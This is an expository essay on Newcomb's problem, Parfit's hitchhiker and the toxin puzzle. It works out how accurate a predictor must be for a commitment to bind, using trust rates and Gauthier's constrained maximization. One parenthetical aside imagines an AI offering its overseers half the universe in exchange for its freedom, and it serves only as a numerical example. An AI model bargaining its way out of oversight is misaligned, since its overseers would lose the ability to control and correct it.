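# How Accurate a Predictor Must Be for a Commitment to Bind

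## What it means for a prediction to bind an agent

Some promises are worth making only if the other party can tell beforehand whether the promiser will keep them. One party gives something now in return for something later, and nobody can enforce the promise, so the first party (the predictor) has to act on a forecast of what the other (the agent) will do. Decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose given its beliefs and aims, has discussed such cases since 1969, when the philosopher Robert Nozick published a puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb had devised. An agent that would keep its word gets the benefit, but by the time it has to act, keeping its word no longer gains it anything. Philosophers disagree about whether a rational agent would still do so. The answer affects how much the predictor's accuracy is worth to the agent.

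### Three cases

The best-known story of this kind is from Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A traveller's car breaks down in a desert, and the only other driver there is a stranger. He offers her a large reward to drive him home, but can pay only after they arrive. He never does what he believes will be worse for himself, and once he is home, paying would be worse for him than not paying. He therefore knows that he would break the promise. The driver can see this too, because a blush or his tone of voice always gives him away when he lies, so he spends the night in the desert. A trustworthy traveller would have got home and been better off, even after paying the reward.

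Parfit argues that the traveller cannot decide to keep the promise, however much the decision would benefit him, because nobody can decide to do what he knows he will not do. If he could decide this, he would already have to believe that he sometimes acts against his own interest, and he would then be a different sort of person from the one in the story.

*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) puts numbers on the case. The agent is dying, and being left behind would be as bad for it as losing $1,000,000. The driver wants $1,000 from a cash machine in the city. She cannot enforce payment, but she detects lies with 99 percent accuracy. In *Parfit's Hitchhiker* (Yudkowsky, 2016), the driver is Paul Ekman, a psychologist known for his work on fleeting facial expressions. He also asks whether the agent has really thought through what it will do in town, and watches its face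 as it answers.

In Newcomb's original problem, a transparent box A holds $1,000 and an opaque box B holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or only box B. A predictor whose past forecasts were 99 percent correct first puts the million in box B if she expects the agent to take only that box, and leaves it empty otherwise. She then goes away, and the agent chooses.

The third case comes from *The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka, 1983). A billionaire offers a million dollars to anyone who, at midnight tonight, intends to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin causes one day of painful illness and no lasting harm. A brain scanner checks for the intention at midnight, the money is in the bank by ten the next morning, and the winner is then free not to drink. The contract forbids outside help, such as hiring a hitman to punish a failure to drink or a hypnotist to implant the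 intention. But someone who plans to change his mind in the morning does not intend to drink.

In each case the reward depends on a prediction about the agent, and the agent faces the costly act when it can no longer affect the reward. Greene (2013), in *Rationality and Success*, makes the parallel exact for the first two. He gives the hitchhiker's rescue and payment the values of Newcomb's two prizes and calls the result an "open" Newcomb problem, because the agent already knows the prediction when it chooses. He also argues that the hitchhiker's blushes are incidental. A driver who learns that the hitchhiker now intends to pay, but expects him to change his mind, has no reason to stop for him. His beliefs, intentions and dispositions (settled tendencies to act a certain way in a certain situation) matter to her only as evidence of whether he will pay.

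The toxin puzzle is a less clear example of a prediction binding an agent. The billionaire pays for an intention, whatever the agent goes on to do, and Greene concludes that the puzzle does not penalise people for the choices they make. If someone could hold the intention at midnight and drop it at one minute past, he would collect the money and stay well. The scanner predicts whether people will drink only to the extent that they cannot do this. Kavka thought they mostly cannot, because he took an intention to be a disposition based on reasons for acting. On this view, a person with no reason to drink has nothing to base the intention on, however good his reasons for wanting to have it.

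### Three moments of choice

Causal decision theory (CDT) recommends the act whose causal effects are best. Evidential decision theory (EDT) recommends the act that would be the best news about how things turn out. Policy-based theories choose the rule for acting that does best, counting the rule's effect on those who predict the agent. They include functional decision theory (Yudkowsky and Soares) and updateless decision theory, which picks the best plan for every situation in advance and keeps to it when the agent learns which situation it is in. Each theory's advice depends on when the agent consults it.

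| Moment | CDT | EDT | Policy-based theories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the prediction | Acquire the disposition to pay, if possible | The same | Nothing to acquire: the agent would pay anyway |
| After the prediction, while the agent does not know the result (closed boxes) | Take both boxes | Take only box B | Take only box B |
| After the agent learns the result (in town, or with open boxes) | Keep the $1,000 | Keep the $1,000 | Give up the $1,000 |

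Before the prediction is made, there is hardly any dispute. A change in the agent can still cause a better forecast, and CDT counts that as an effect like any other. A CDT agent would therefore sign a contract that forced it to take one box, provided the contract took effect before the predictor decided. Yudkowsky and Soares point out an odd consequence, which is that a CDT agent free to rewrite itself would give up CDT for all future predictions but keep using it for predictions already made. Parfit reaches a similar result from the theory that each person's rational aim is that his own life go as well as possible. On that theory, people who are harmed by their own strictly self-interested character should get rid of it if they can.

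The last condition matters a good deal. Parfit mentions forming habits, changing one's job, reading certain books and having children as ways to change one's motives, but these are too slow for someone at the roadside with a car approaching. A contract with penalties is quicker, but it changes the later choice by making refusal expensive, so that paying becomes the selfish thing to do. Greene rightly treats that as a different problem. In many versions of Newcomb's problem, moreover, the agent first hears of the prediction when the boxes are already in front of it, so it never had a chance to prepare. A theory on which people should stick to resolutions they have actually made doesn't help such an agent, because it has made none. Greene therefore proposes that agents follow the plan that would have had the greatest expected value at the beginning, whether or not they thought of it then.

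After the forecast is made, but before box B is opened, CDT and EDT recommend different choices. The CDT agent reasons that box B holds a fixed sum and that taking both boxes yields that sum plus $1,000, so it takes both. The EDT agent treats each choice as evidence about what box B holds. At 99 percent accuracy, it expects $990,000 if it takes only box B and $11,000 if it takes both (the sure $1,000 plus a 1 percent chance of the million), so it takes only box B.

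The functional decision theorist also leaves box A, but for a different reason. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the agent and the predictor's model of the agent to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Neither influences the other, but if both work, they give the same answer to the same sum. An agent deciding what to do is working out what its decision procedure will output, and a good predictor has in effect already run that procedure. So the agent evaluates each option together with the forecast that would have matched it. If the model is rough or the agent is partly random, the connection between decision and forecast is weaker, but it does not disappear.

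A medical example shows how this differs from EDT. Suppose smoking does no harm, but a lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer. Standard EDT advises against smoking because choosing to smoke would be evidence of having the lesion. Functional decision theory, like CDT, permits smoking because the lesion contains no model of anyone's reasoning and does not depend on what the agent decides.

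Once the agent is in town, EDT no longer recommends paying the $1,000, because the agent already knows it has been rescued and paying would only be evidence that it is $1,000 poorer. CDT recommends refusing, as before. An agent that follows either theory and can foresee its own refusal cannot honestly promise to pay, so the driver leaves it in the desert. EDT's advice changes in the same way in Newcomb's problem if box B is transparent and the agent can see the million inside. Greene takes this reversal as grounds for rejecting EDT. An agent facing a closed box knows that EDT would advise taking the $1,000 once the box was open, whether the box was full or empty, so Greene argues that it should not refuse the money merely because it has not looked. Yudkowsky and Soares note the related oddity that an EDT agent about to face transparent boxes would pay for a blindfold.

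Policy-based theories still recommend paying. As Yudkowsky describes it, the updateless agent works out that the best plan is to hand over the money on seeing the city, and it does not recalculate when it gets there. Agents of the other two kinds can also pay if they still have a disposition to pay when they reach town. A trustworthy person pays without any new theory of rationality. A CDT agent that expects to feel terrible guilt for not paying may also pay, but only because it judges that losing the money is better than feeling the guilt.

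In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz (2018) prefers to get cooperative agents in roughly this way, by leaving CDT alone and building an agent that cares what happens to others, or one too proud to give in to blackmail. He accepts that such an agent would still take both boxes from Newcomb's predictor, but thinks that such predictors practically never turn up. Greene agrees that the closed-box version is rare, but he finds open-box versions everywhere, in decisions about tenure, marriage, parole and security clearances, where people reward others for what they expect them to do. He also finds them within a single person. Suppose a runner can get himself out of the house only by promising to stop after three laps instead of his usual four. If he foresees that he would run the fourth, he will stay at home. Concern for others would not help him, so Schwarz's remedy seems to cover many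 cases but not all.

### Rational acts and rational dispositions

Everyone in this debate accepts that travellers who would pay do better in the desert than travellers who would not, but they disagree about whether paying is rational. Some hold that if it is rational to be the sort of agent that pays, it is rational to pay. Others hold that paying is irrational, even though an agent can have excellent reasons to make itself irrational in this way.

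David Gauthier did the most to develop the first position. He argued, in Darwall's (2022) summary, that a theory on which it is always rational to maximise one's own utility defeats itself, because people who follow it often cannot make the agreements that would serve them best. Gauthier proposed instead that a disposition is rational if having it can be expected to be best for the agent, and that an act is rational if it comes from such a disposition.

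Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, attacked this view by asking when the disposition has to be beneficial. Suppose it is enough that the agent had good reason to acquire it. A man on a desert island who faces constant threats makes himself disposed to ignore them, which is his best protection against becoming a slave. By bad luck, the other islander, who has a bomb, then threatens to blow them both up unless the man gives him a coconut. Gauthier's rule makes it rational to refuse and die. Gauthier later required that the agent still have reason to think that acquiring the disposition made its life go better. But Parfit could adapt the case by supposing that the disposition had saved the man's life some years earlier. It would then have benefited him overall, and the rule would again make it rational to die.

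A third version would require that the disposition benefit the agent at the time of acting. This avoids the absurd death, but it also frees the hitchhiker from having to pay. Being trustworthy helped him while he was negotiating for the ride, but in town it only costs him money, unless he is negotiating another agreement.

Gauthier's later view, in *Assure and Threaten* (1994), handles promises better than threats. As MacIntosh (2022) summarises it, a rational person does not carry out an intention if she expects that doing so will leave her worse off than if she had never had it. This test permits the hitchhiker to pay, since a man who intended to pay, got home and paid is better off than one who had no such intention and stayed in the desert. It usually rules out carrying out a threat that has failed to deter. Finkelstein argues that the difficulty Gauthier saw in threats extends to assurances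 that involve risk, and a fallible predictor introduces risk. The order of events partly protects the hitchhiker, because if the driver wrongly judges him dishonest, he loses the ride but does not pay for it. Someone who leaves $1,000 beside a closed box can give up that money and still find the box empty if the predictor was wrong.

Parfit supports the opposite view with a case he calls Schelling's Answer to Armed Robbery. A robber threatens to shoot a man's children one by one unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him briefly insane, so threats cannot influence him and the robber's best course is to flee. Taking the drug was rational, but the man's acts under its influence are not. In Parfit's later version, they include burning his own manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. The robber has watched him swallow the drug and knows what it does, so these acts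 do not protect the man any further. Parfit concludes that policies of this sort require the disposition but not the acts, which are unwelcome side effects.

This seems right about the drug, but it is less clear that it carries over to the hitchhiker. The madman could in principle have done nothing foolish while the drug lasted and been just as safe. An accurate driver, however, gives the ride only to someone who will in fact pay, so he would not pick up a traveller who is disposed to pay but reliably doesn't.

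Defenders of two-boxing argue much as Parfit does. Allan Gibbard and William Harper, whom Greene quotes, observed that if a good predictor richly rewards people she expects to be irrational, irrational people will get rich. David Lewis similarly wrote that the millions "were reserved for the irrational". Greene objects that the predictor doesn't care whether anyone is rational. She rewards a guilt-ridden CDT agent who will refuse the $1,000 for good causal reasons, and she gives nothing to an agent who will take it by mistake. Yudkowsky and Soares likewise distinguish a problem that rewards a way of deciding, such as always picking the alphabetically first option, from one that rewards the predicted act, however the agent arrives at it. They add that if it is rational to precommit to an act, it should also be rational to behave predictably as though one had. Their main argument, though, is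 that agents who follow their theory get more of what they want.

Schwarz questions how functional decision theory is compared with CDT. Among agents who see a full box, those who take both boxes get $1,001,000 and those who take one get $1,000,000, so CDT does better. Functional decision theory does better only if one also counts that its followers see more full boxes. He grants that this is a sensible way to count for an engineer designing an agent, but the result still depends on the agent's surroundings, and someone might set out to punish followers of functional decision theory. He also objects that the theory requires working out what would happen if a fixed mathematical function had a different output, and nobody has a good account of how to reason from an impossible supposition. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that this part is unfinished. On the basic question of whether to pay, Schwarz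 thinks neither side can prove its case from neutral premises.

The older literature on nuclear deterrence has the same division. In *Nuclear Intentions*, Dworkin (1985) placed Kavka and Lewis among those who treat making a threat and carrying it out as logically separate questions. He counted himself and Gauthier among those who think a legitimate threat needs no second justification when the time comes to act on it.

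This dispute matters less for judging a predictor than its length suggests. Parfit notes that the standard self-interest theory and Gauthier's revision of it agree on which dispositions to acquire, and differ only over whether the resulting acts are rational. The dispute matters in practice for agents that never do what they believe to be irrational. If such an agent comes to believe, as Parfit does, that paying the driver is irrational, it will not pay, and a driver who predicts this accurately will leave it behind. Parfit grants that a disposition may be harder to acquire for someone who thinks it irrational to act on it.

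### Binding and the trust rates

A predictor's accuracy gives an agent a reason only if the agent can still respond to it. A CDT agent in front of closed boxes gains $1,000 by taking both, whether the predictor is right 51 percent of the time or 99.99 percent. For an EDT agent, that difference matters until box B is opened. For an agent that follows a policy-based theory, accuracy matters both before and after the prediction. It matters to any agent before the prediction, if the agent has time and some way to change. A more accurate driver doesn't help a traveller who reaches the roadside as a settled promise-breaker and cannot change, since her accuracy only makes her more likely to leave him there.

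A commitment *binds* an agent when, given how the predictor responds, being an agent that keeps it serves the agent's own aims better than being one that breaks it. This comparison includes both the burden of keeping the commitment and the benefit of being trusted. This definition does not require that paying in town be rational, so Parfit and Gauthier can both use it. A commitment can therefore bind an agent that will break it, as it does the traveller in the original story, who would have done better as a man of his word. Someone who would pay out of gratitude, even to a driver who could not read him at all, has a reason to pay that does not come from the prediction.

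How the predictor responds comes down to two probabilities, the trust rates. The first, q1, is the chance that the predictor trusts the agent if it would keep its word. The second, q0, is the chance that the predictor trusts the same agent if it would break it. Greene describes the hitchhiker's prospects in this form, with a 90 percent chance of rescue if he would pay and 10 percent if he would not, so that q1 = 0.9 and q0 = 0.1. Wapner (2024) does something similar for the toxin puzzle, replacing Kavka's perfect scanner with a lie detector that has one rate for recognising true statements of intention and another for catching false ones. A perfect detector gives q1 = 1 and q0 = 0, and one that works by chance alone gives 0.5 for both. (Wapner's machine reads what the person intends now, so its rates match the trust rates only if intentions last until the afternoon.)

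Both numbers are necessary. A driver who picks up everyone she meets never misjudges an honest traveller, so her q1 is 1. Her q0 is also 1, so honesty gains the traveller nothing and costs him $1,000. The phrase "the same agent" matters too. If drivers turn away promise-breakers because most of them look disreputable, a respectable-looking promise-breaker may still get a ride, and his own q0 is higher than the figure for promise-breakers in general. A prediction binds an agent to the extent that keeping or breaking the commitment changes the forecast about that agent. A small change can be enough when the stakes are lopsided. For Newcomb's standard prizes, Greene puts the necessary reliability at just over 0.5005.

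## Calculating how accurate the predictor must be

Greene's figure of 0.5005 follows from a short calculation. An agent that takes only box B finds the million there with probability q1, so on average it gets q1 × $1,000,000. An agent that takes both boxes finds the million with probability q0 and gets the visible $1,000 in any case, for an average of q0 × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Taking one box has the higher expected value when

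q1 − q0 > 1,000 / 1,000,000 = 0.001

If the predictor recognises both kinds of agent with the same accuracy r, then q1 = r and q0 = 1 − r, so q1 − q0 = 2r − 1. This exceeds 0.001 when r is above 0.5005.

A CDT agent can use this result only before the prediction, when q1 and q0 are the chances of a full box that each disposition would bring about. An EDT agent can use it even in front of the closed boxes, where q1 and q0 are the probabilities of a full box given each choice.

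### Nozick and Lewis on accuracy

Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, reached the same threshold without assuming that the predictor is equally accurate for both kinds of agent. He averaged two of the agent's estimates: the chance that the prediction is right if the agent takes the thousand, and the chance that it is right if the agent declines. Declining has the higher expected value when this average exceeds (1 + 0.001)/2, or 0.5005. The average equals (1 + q1 − q0)/2, so Lewis's condition is equivalent to the inequality above.

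Only the difference between q1 and q0 matters, so a predictor can be wrong about most agents of one kind and still meet the condition. Suppose she fills the box for 2 percent of the people who will take one box and for 1 percent of those who will take both. She misjudges 98 percent of the one-boxers, but they still average $20,000, while the two-boxers average $11,000.

Nozick thought the puzzle needed a far better predictor. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, quotes Nozick's 1969 remark that "It is crucial that the predictor is almost certain to be correct", along with his presumption in the same paper that everyone would take both boxes if the probability of a correct prediction were only 0.6. At that accuracy one-boxers average $600,000 and two-boxers $401,000, so EDT still recommends one box. Lewis, by contrast, held that the two conceptions of rationality conflict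 even when the agent thinks the predictor does little better than chance.

Nozick was guessing what people would do, while Lewis was working out how accurate the predictor must be for two theories to disagree. Both favoured taking both boxes, and Lewis would have done so however reliable the predictor was.

Neal believes that Nozick guessed wrong and that many people would take one box at 0.6. His evidence is fairly weak. Philosophers often discuss the problem with a "modest" accuracy, as he says, but his examples are mostly of 90 percent, not 60. He has a better point about the usual argument for one-boxing, which is that people who take one box get more on average. Arif Ahmed and Huw Price give this argument for a predictor who is right 95 percent of the time, and it works equally well at 51 percent. Someone who finds it convincing at 95 percent needs another reason to switch to two boxes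 at 60. Neal mentions one possible reason, that a person can more easily believe himself to be an exception to a record of 90 percent than to one of 99.99 percent. But that is a doubt about whether the record applies to him, and it does not change the threshold.

For agents that choose at random, the proportion of correct predictions can mislead in the opposite direction. Nozick avoided the issue by stipulating that the predictor leaves box B empty if she foresees that the agent will randomise. Neal describes an alternative from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in which the predictor foresees the probability p that the agent will take one box and fills box B with probability p. If the agent tosses a fair coin, she is right only half the time, even though her response depends closely on p. Each increase of 0.1 in p adds $100,000 to the agent's expected winnings from box B and takes away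 only $100 from box A, so EDT recommends taking one box for certain. Unlike the proportion of correct predictions, the gap between the trust rates reflects how closely her response depends on the agent.

### How the prizes move the threshold

The 0.001 in the calculation is the ratio of the two prizes, so the threshold for symmetric accuracy in any version of Newcomb's problem is

r > (1 + smaller prize / larger prize) / 2

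Authors sometimes make the larger prize only 100 or 10 times the smaller one. Neal suggests they do this because an agent is more likely to value such sums in proportion to their size. A ratio of 100 raises the threshold to 0.505, and a ratio of 10 raises it to 0.55. If box A held $500,000, the predictor would have to be right more than 75% of the time, and if it held $1 million, she could never be accurate enough. Lewis noted that when the visible prize is large enough relative to the hidden one, the theories no longer conflict, and all of them recommend taking it.

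The relevant ratio is between what the prizes are worth to the agent, which may differ from their ratio in dollars. Most people would get more out of their first thousand dollars than out of a thousand added to a million. A simple way to represent this is to let the value of a sum be its square root. For someone with no other money, $1,000 is then worth about 31.6 units, $1,000,000 is worth 1,000, and $1,001,000 is worth about 1,000.5. Taking one box is better when

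1,000r > 1,000.5(1 − r) + 31.6r

which gives r above about 0.508. Lewis expected the ratio of values to be "perhaps somewhat more" than 0.001 for an agent of this kind. But putting 31.6/1,000 straight into his formula gives 0.516, which is too high, because the formula assumes that the thousand is worth as much to a millionaire as to someone with nothing. Here it adds 31.6 units if box B is empty and only half a unit if box B is full.

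The effect is smaller for people who already have money. With $50,000 in savings and the same square-root rule, the threshold falls to about 0.5008. Diminishing value therefore does little to support Nozick's guess about a predictor who is right 60 percent of the time. A person would have to value $1,000 about a third as much as $1,000,000 to prefer both boxes at that accuracy because of what the money is worth to him. Someone who needs exactly $1,000 by tonight to pay off a dangerous creditor might value it that much, but hardly anyone else would.

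### When the agent pays only if it gets the benefit

The one-boxer gives up the $1,000 whether or not there is anything in box B. The hitchhiker pays only if he gets the ride, which makes his promise cheaper to keep. Let B be the benefit of the ride to him and c the cost of paying. If he would pay, the driver takes him with probability q1 and he ends up with B − c, so his expected gain is q1(B − c). If he would not pay, it is q0B. Keeping the promise is better when q1(B − c) is greater than q0B, and dividing both sides by q1B turns this into

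1 − q0/q1 > c/B

The right-hand side is the price share, which is the fraction of the benefit that the agent has to hand back. For a driver with symmetric accuracy r, the condition becomes r > 1/(2 − c/B).

In the version where a dying agent would owe $1,000 and values his life at $1,000,000, the price share is 0.001. The driver then needs an accuracy of only about 0.50025, roughly half as far above chance as Newcomb's predictor needs to be. At this price, almost any sign of honesty that she can read with better than chance accuracy would give the agent a reason to be honest. She might still not stop for him on so weak a sign, since stopping has drawbacks for her too.

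If the driver asked for a tenth of the benefit, she would have to be right more than about 52.6 percent of the time. At half the benefit, she must be more than twice as likely to pick up a traveller who would pay as she would be to pick up the same traveller if he would not. With symmetric accuracy, this means r above two thirds. (An AI that offered its overseers half the universe in exchange for its freedom would be making a promise at this price, if it valued the universe in proportion to its share.)

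The table compares the accuracy that each kind of promise requires.

| Price share | Agent pays in any case (Newcomb) | Agent pays only if trusted (hitchhiker) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.5005 | 0.50025 |
| 0.01 | 0.505 | 0.5025 |
| 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.526 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.667 |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.909 |

Weak accuracy is enough only when keeping a promise means giving up a small share of what it brings. The best-known examples obscure this because keeping the promise costs only a thousandth of what it brings, which is unusually little. Suppose that a borrower can turn a loan of $1,000 into $1,200 by the end of the year and will then owe $1,050. The courts will not act if he defaults, and no other lender will hear of it. Repaying costs him seven eighths of what the loan brings in, so the lender must be right more than about 89 percent of the time for her judgement to give him a reason to be someone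 who repays.

The same formula gives the highest price that a particular predictor can support. At the rates Greene uses, the driver picks up 90 percent of travellers like this one if they would pay and 10 percent if they would not. She can then support a price of up to eight ninths of the benefit, or about $889,000 for a life worth $1,000,000. Yudkowsky and Soares's driver detects lies with 99 percent accuracy, which raises the limit to close to $990,000, so she is much more accurate than a $1,000 promise requires.

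The hitchhiker's case depends on the ratio of the trust rates, whereas Newcomb's problem depends on their difference, so a predictor who rarely trusts anyone can still make it worthwhile for the hitchhiker to commit to paying. A driver who rarely stops might take the traveller 2 percent of the time if he would pay and 0.5 percent of the time if he would not. The difference is only 0.015, so a Newcomb predictor with those rates would give an agent reason to forgo at most $15,000 when the other box might hold a million. But the driver is four times as likely to take the traveller if he would pay, so her rates can support a price of up to three quarters of the benefit. An honest traveller loses nothing when she drives past, so her reluctance makes honesty useful less often but does not lower the price worth paying when she stops.

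A predictor's two kinds of error are therefore not equally important. A driver with q1 = 0.8 and q0 = 0.2 has a limit of 75 percent of the benefit. If she never turned away an honest traveller, the limit would rise only to 80 percent. If she instead never picked up a dishonest one, it would rise to the full benefit, even though she still left a fifth of the honest travellers in the desert.

These results assume that being honest costs the traveller nothing until he pays. That is often untrue. Parfit's ways of changing one's motives take time and effort, and a person who has made himself unable to break promises may also lose opportunities elsewhere. If f stands for the costs that the agent bears whether or not the predictor trusts it, the general condition is

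(q1 − q0)B > q1c + f

Newcomb's problem is the special case where c is zero and f is the $1,000, and the hitchhiker's problem is the case where f is zero. Fixed costs remove much of the advantage of a suspicious predictor. For example, with the driver who hardly ever stops, a life worth $1,000,000 and a payment of $1,000, honesty raises the traveller's expected gain by $14,980. If he would have to give up more than that to become honest, he does better to stay as he is.

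### When both parties are predictors

In the cases so far, one party predicts and the other acts. In many agreements, each party must do both. The usual model is the prisoner's dilemma, a two-player game in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection.

Lewis built a version of the prisoner's dilemma with Newcomb's prizes. Each of two prisoners can take a visible thousand dollars, and each receives a million if the other leaves his own thousand alone. Neither can influence the other. The other prisoner's choice serves as the prediction because he is a rough copy of the agent in the same situation. If he is as likely to match the agent when the agent takes the thousand as when the agent leaves it, EDT recommends leaving it once the chance of a match exceeds 0.5005. Because so little accuracy is needed, Lewis thought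 that ordinary prisoner's dilemmas, which he called "deplorably common", were the most down-to-earth Newcomb problems available.

The players described by Capraro and Halpern (2016), in *Translucent Players*, do influence each other, or at least believe that they do. The paper aims to explain why people cooperate with strangers in one-off anonymous experiments. A player who cooperates pays c to give the other player a benefit b. He starts out intending to cooperate, and he thinks that if he changes his mind, the other will notice with probability α, through some sign of guilt perhaps, and will then defect as well. Otherwise he expects the other to cooperate with probability β. By cooperating he expects βb − c, and by defecting he expects (1 − α)βb. He should therefore cooperate if and only if

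αβb > c

The trust rates here are q1 = β and q0 = (1 − α)β, which gives the same inequality as in Newcomb's problem, and a low rate of cooperation weakens the effect of detection. Suppose half of the other players cooperate. If the benefit is ten times the cost, the break-even chance of detection is 20 percent. If the benefit is only three times the cost, the chance must be above two thirds, and if it is twice the cost, even certain detection is not enough. The result depends on what the player believes α to be. Capraro and Halpern cite experiments in which liars overestimated how easily others could detect their lies, and people who make this mistake will sometimes keep commitments that do not bind them.

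Gauthier's agents have an advantage over these players because they try to judge the other party's disposition before deciding whether to cooperate. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), he compares two dispositions. A straightforward maximizer always does what is best for itself, given what it expects others to do. A constrained maximizer cooperates when it expects to do better that way than if nobody cooperated, and it defects against those it expects to defect. Mintoff (1993), in *Rational Intention, Rational Action*, explains that Gauthier's first argument for constraint assumes transparent agents, whose dispositions everyone can see. Constrained maximizers then cooperate with one another and nobody can exploit them, so they do better than straightforward maximizers as long as they have any chance of meeting another constrained maximizer.

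Gauthier then considered translucent agents, whose dispositions others can judge better than by guessing, but not with certainty. Constraint is now risky, and whether it benefits an agent depends on how often people misjudge each other. Suppose an agent gets 1 if it exploits a cooperator, 2/3 if both cooperate, 1/3 if both defect, and 0 if the other exploits it. Let s be the share of constrained maximizers in the population. Let p be the chance that two constrained maximizers recognise each other and cooperate when they meet, and let q be the chance that a straightforward maximizer exploits a constrained one when they meet.

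Both kinds of agent can count on 1/3 from mutual defection, so it is enough to compare their gains and losses from that starting point. A constrained maximizer gains 1/3 with probability sp, when it meets another and they cooperate. It loses 1/3 with probability (1 − s)q, when it trusts the wrong person. A straightforward maximizer gains 2/3 with probability sq, when it finds a victim, and it never loses anything. Constraint is the better disposition when

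sp/3 − (1 − s)q/3 > 2sq/3

Multiplying by 3 and dividing by sq gives

p/q > 2 + (1 − s)/s

If half the population is constrained, two cooperators must be more than 3 times as likely to recognise each other as a cooperator is to fall victim to a straightforward maximizer. If only a tenth is constrained, they must be more than 11 times as likely. Even when nearly everyone is constrained, they must be more than twice as likely.

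The 2 in this condition is the hitchhiker's threshold. With these payoffs, the agent gains 2/3 from the other party's cooperation and loses 1/3 by cooperating in return. Because the loss is half the gain, a predictor must be more than twice as likely to trust the agent if it would keep its word as if it would not. The remaining term, (1 − s)/s, accounts for the risk that the agent will trust somebody who defects. The hitchhiker does not face this risk, because the driver acts first and he pays only after she has delivered him.

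With symmetric accuracy, so that p = r and q = 1 − r, an agent needs r above 0.75 in an evenly divided population and above about 0.917 in one where a tenth are cooperators. With the payoffs used here, setting p equal to r gives the correct threshold, even though two cooperators whose errors are independent both read each other correctly only with probability r². In the other cases, one may cooperate while the other wrongly defects. *Constrained maximization reconsidered* (Franssen, 1994) improved Gauthier's model by allowing for such accidental exploitation. Each cooperator is as likely to gain 2/3 from such a mistake as to lose 1/3, so the average gain from meeting another cooperator is r/3, the same as if p were r.

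The derivation also assumes that two constrained maximizers who recognise each other will cooperate. Mintoff points out that this does not follow from Gauthier's definition. If each will cooperate only if it expects the other to, each may wait for the other, and neither has grounds to expect cooperation. Defining a constrained maximizer as someone who cooperates with constrained maximizers would solve this problem, but the definition would be circular. The philosopher Richmond Campbell proposed looking for some other property that cooperators have and can detect in each other. One of his candidates is a willingness to cooperate after seeing the other party do so. A hitchhiker who would pay on arrival has this property, so on Campbell's proposal each party has to find out the same thing about the other that the driver has to find out about the hitchhiker.

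### Deceivers and changing populations

Parfit (2001) remarked that a better disposition than either of the two Gauthier compares would be to appear trustworthy and break one's promises whenever that was beneficial. Gauthier replied that people are too translucent for this, because they would sometimes fail to hide their intentions while negotiating. This is in effect a claim about the size of q. Someone who can fake honesty almost perfectly gets nearly the same trust whether or not he is honest, so his ratio p/q is close to 1 and constraint doesn't benefit him, however many cooperators the population contains. Gauthier may well be right about most people, but his reply gives a gifted liar no reason to adopt constraint.

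Other critics object to treating s as fixed. Gauthier's agents take into account that others are responding to them when they decide whether to cooperate, but they treat everyone else's dispositions as given when they choose their own. Mintoff sees this as inconsistent, and Franssen similarly argues that the reasoning suits only a single rational actor who joins a population of simple rule-followers. Mintoff suggests a reply for Gauthier, who called the choice among dispositions a "heuristic device" and wanted to establish that it is rational to have the cooperative disposition, whether or not anyone ever chooses it. Mintoff doubts that this reply is enough, because the same question arises about whether others' dispositions stay fixed when an agent considers which disposition it is rational to have.

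The objection is less serious for an agent judging a particular predictor. A traveller at the roadside cannot change the share of honest people, so he can treat it as given. The objection has more force when a whole population reasons this way. Suppose that cooperators are five times as likely to recognise one another as to fall victim to a straightforward maximizer. Cooperators then do better than the others if more than a quarter of the population is already constrained, and each new cooperator increases the advantage of constraint for the rest. If the share is below a quarter, cooperators do worse, and those who can change will stop cooperating. The same accuracy could therefore lead to everyone cooperating or to no one cooperating.

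## Checking that the predictor's accuracy applies to this agent

The accuracy thresholds for Newcomb's problem and the hitchhiker compare the two trust rates of a single agent, whereas a predictor's record compares people who kept their commitments with people who did not. These comparisons can have quite different results, so a predictor with an excellent record may give a particular agent no reason to comply.

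### Two groups and one predictor

Suppose a population is divided into two groups of equal size. In the first group, 80 percent of people take only box B when they face Newcomb's problem, and in the second, 20 percent do. The predictor looks only at which group a person belongs to. She fills box B for everyone in the first group and for nobody in the second. Her predictions are right 80 percent of the time for both one-boxers and two-boxers, so one-boxers average $800,000 and two-boxers average $201,000.

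Within each group, however, the two-boxers do better. In the first group, box B always contains the million, so those who also take box A leave with $1,001,000. In the second group, box B is always empty, so two-boxers leave with $1,000 and one-boxers with nothing. One-boxers are richer on average only because four fifths of them belong to the first group, which she favours.

An agent that knows its group and which way the group tends can therefore work out what is in box B before it chooses, so its choice gives it no further evidence about the prediction. Decision theorists say that the group *screens off* the choice from the prediction. EDT then recommends taking both boxes, as CDT does.

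The evidence returns when the agent knows less. If it does not know its group, its choice is a clue to the group, and the figures for the whole population apply to it. The same happens if it knows its group but not the group's tendency. Suppose it thinks its group is equally likely to be the 80 percent one or the 20 percent one, and regards itself as a typical member. If it takes one box, the probability that it belongs to the 80 percent group, and so that box B is full, is

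(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

The table adds some cases in which the agent is fairly sure of its group's tendency.

| What the agent believes about its group | Chance that box B is full if it takes one box | Chance that box B is full if it takes both | EDT recommends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally likely to be either | 0.8 | 0.2 | One box |
| 90 percent likely to be the 80 percent group | 0.97 | 0.69 | One box |
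| 99.99 percent likely to be the 80 percent group | 0.99998 | 0.9996 | Both |
| Certainly the 80 percent group | 1 | 1 | Both |
| Certainly the 20 percent group | 0 | 0 | Both |

With Newcomb's usual prizes, the agent has to be about 99.97 percent sure before EDT's recommendation changes, because a difference of 0.001 between the two chances justifies leaving box A. If box A held $500,000, being 75 percent sure would be enough. The more a commitment costs, the less an agent needs to know about itself before it can disregard a predictor's record.

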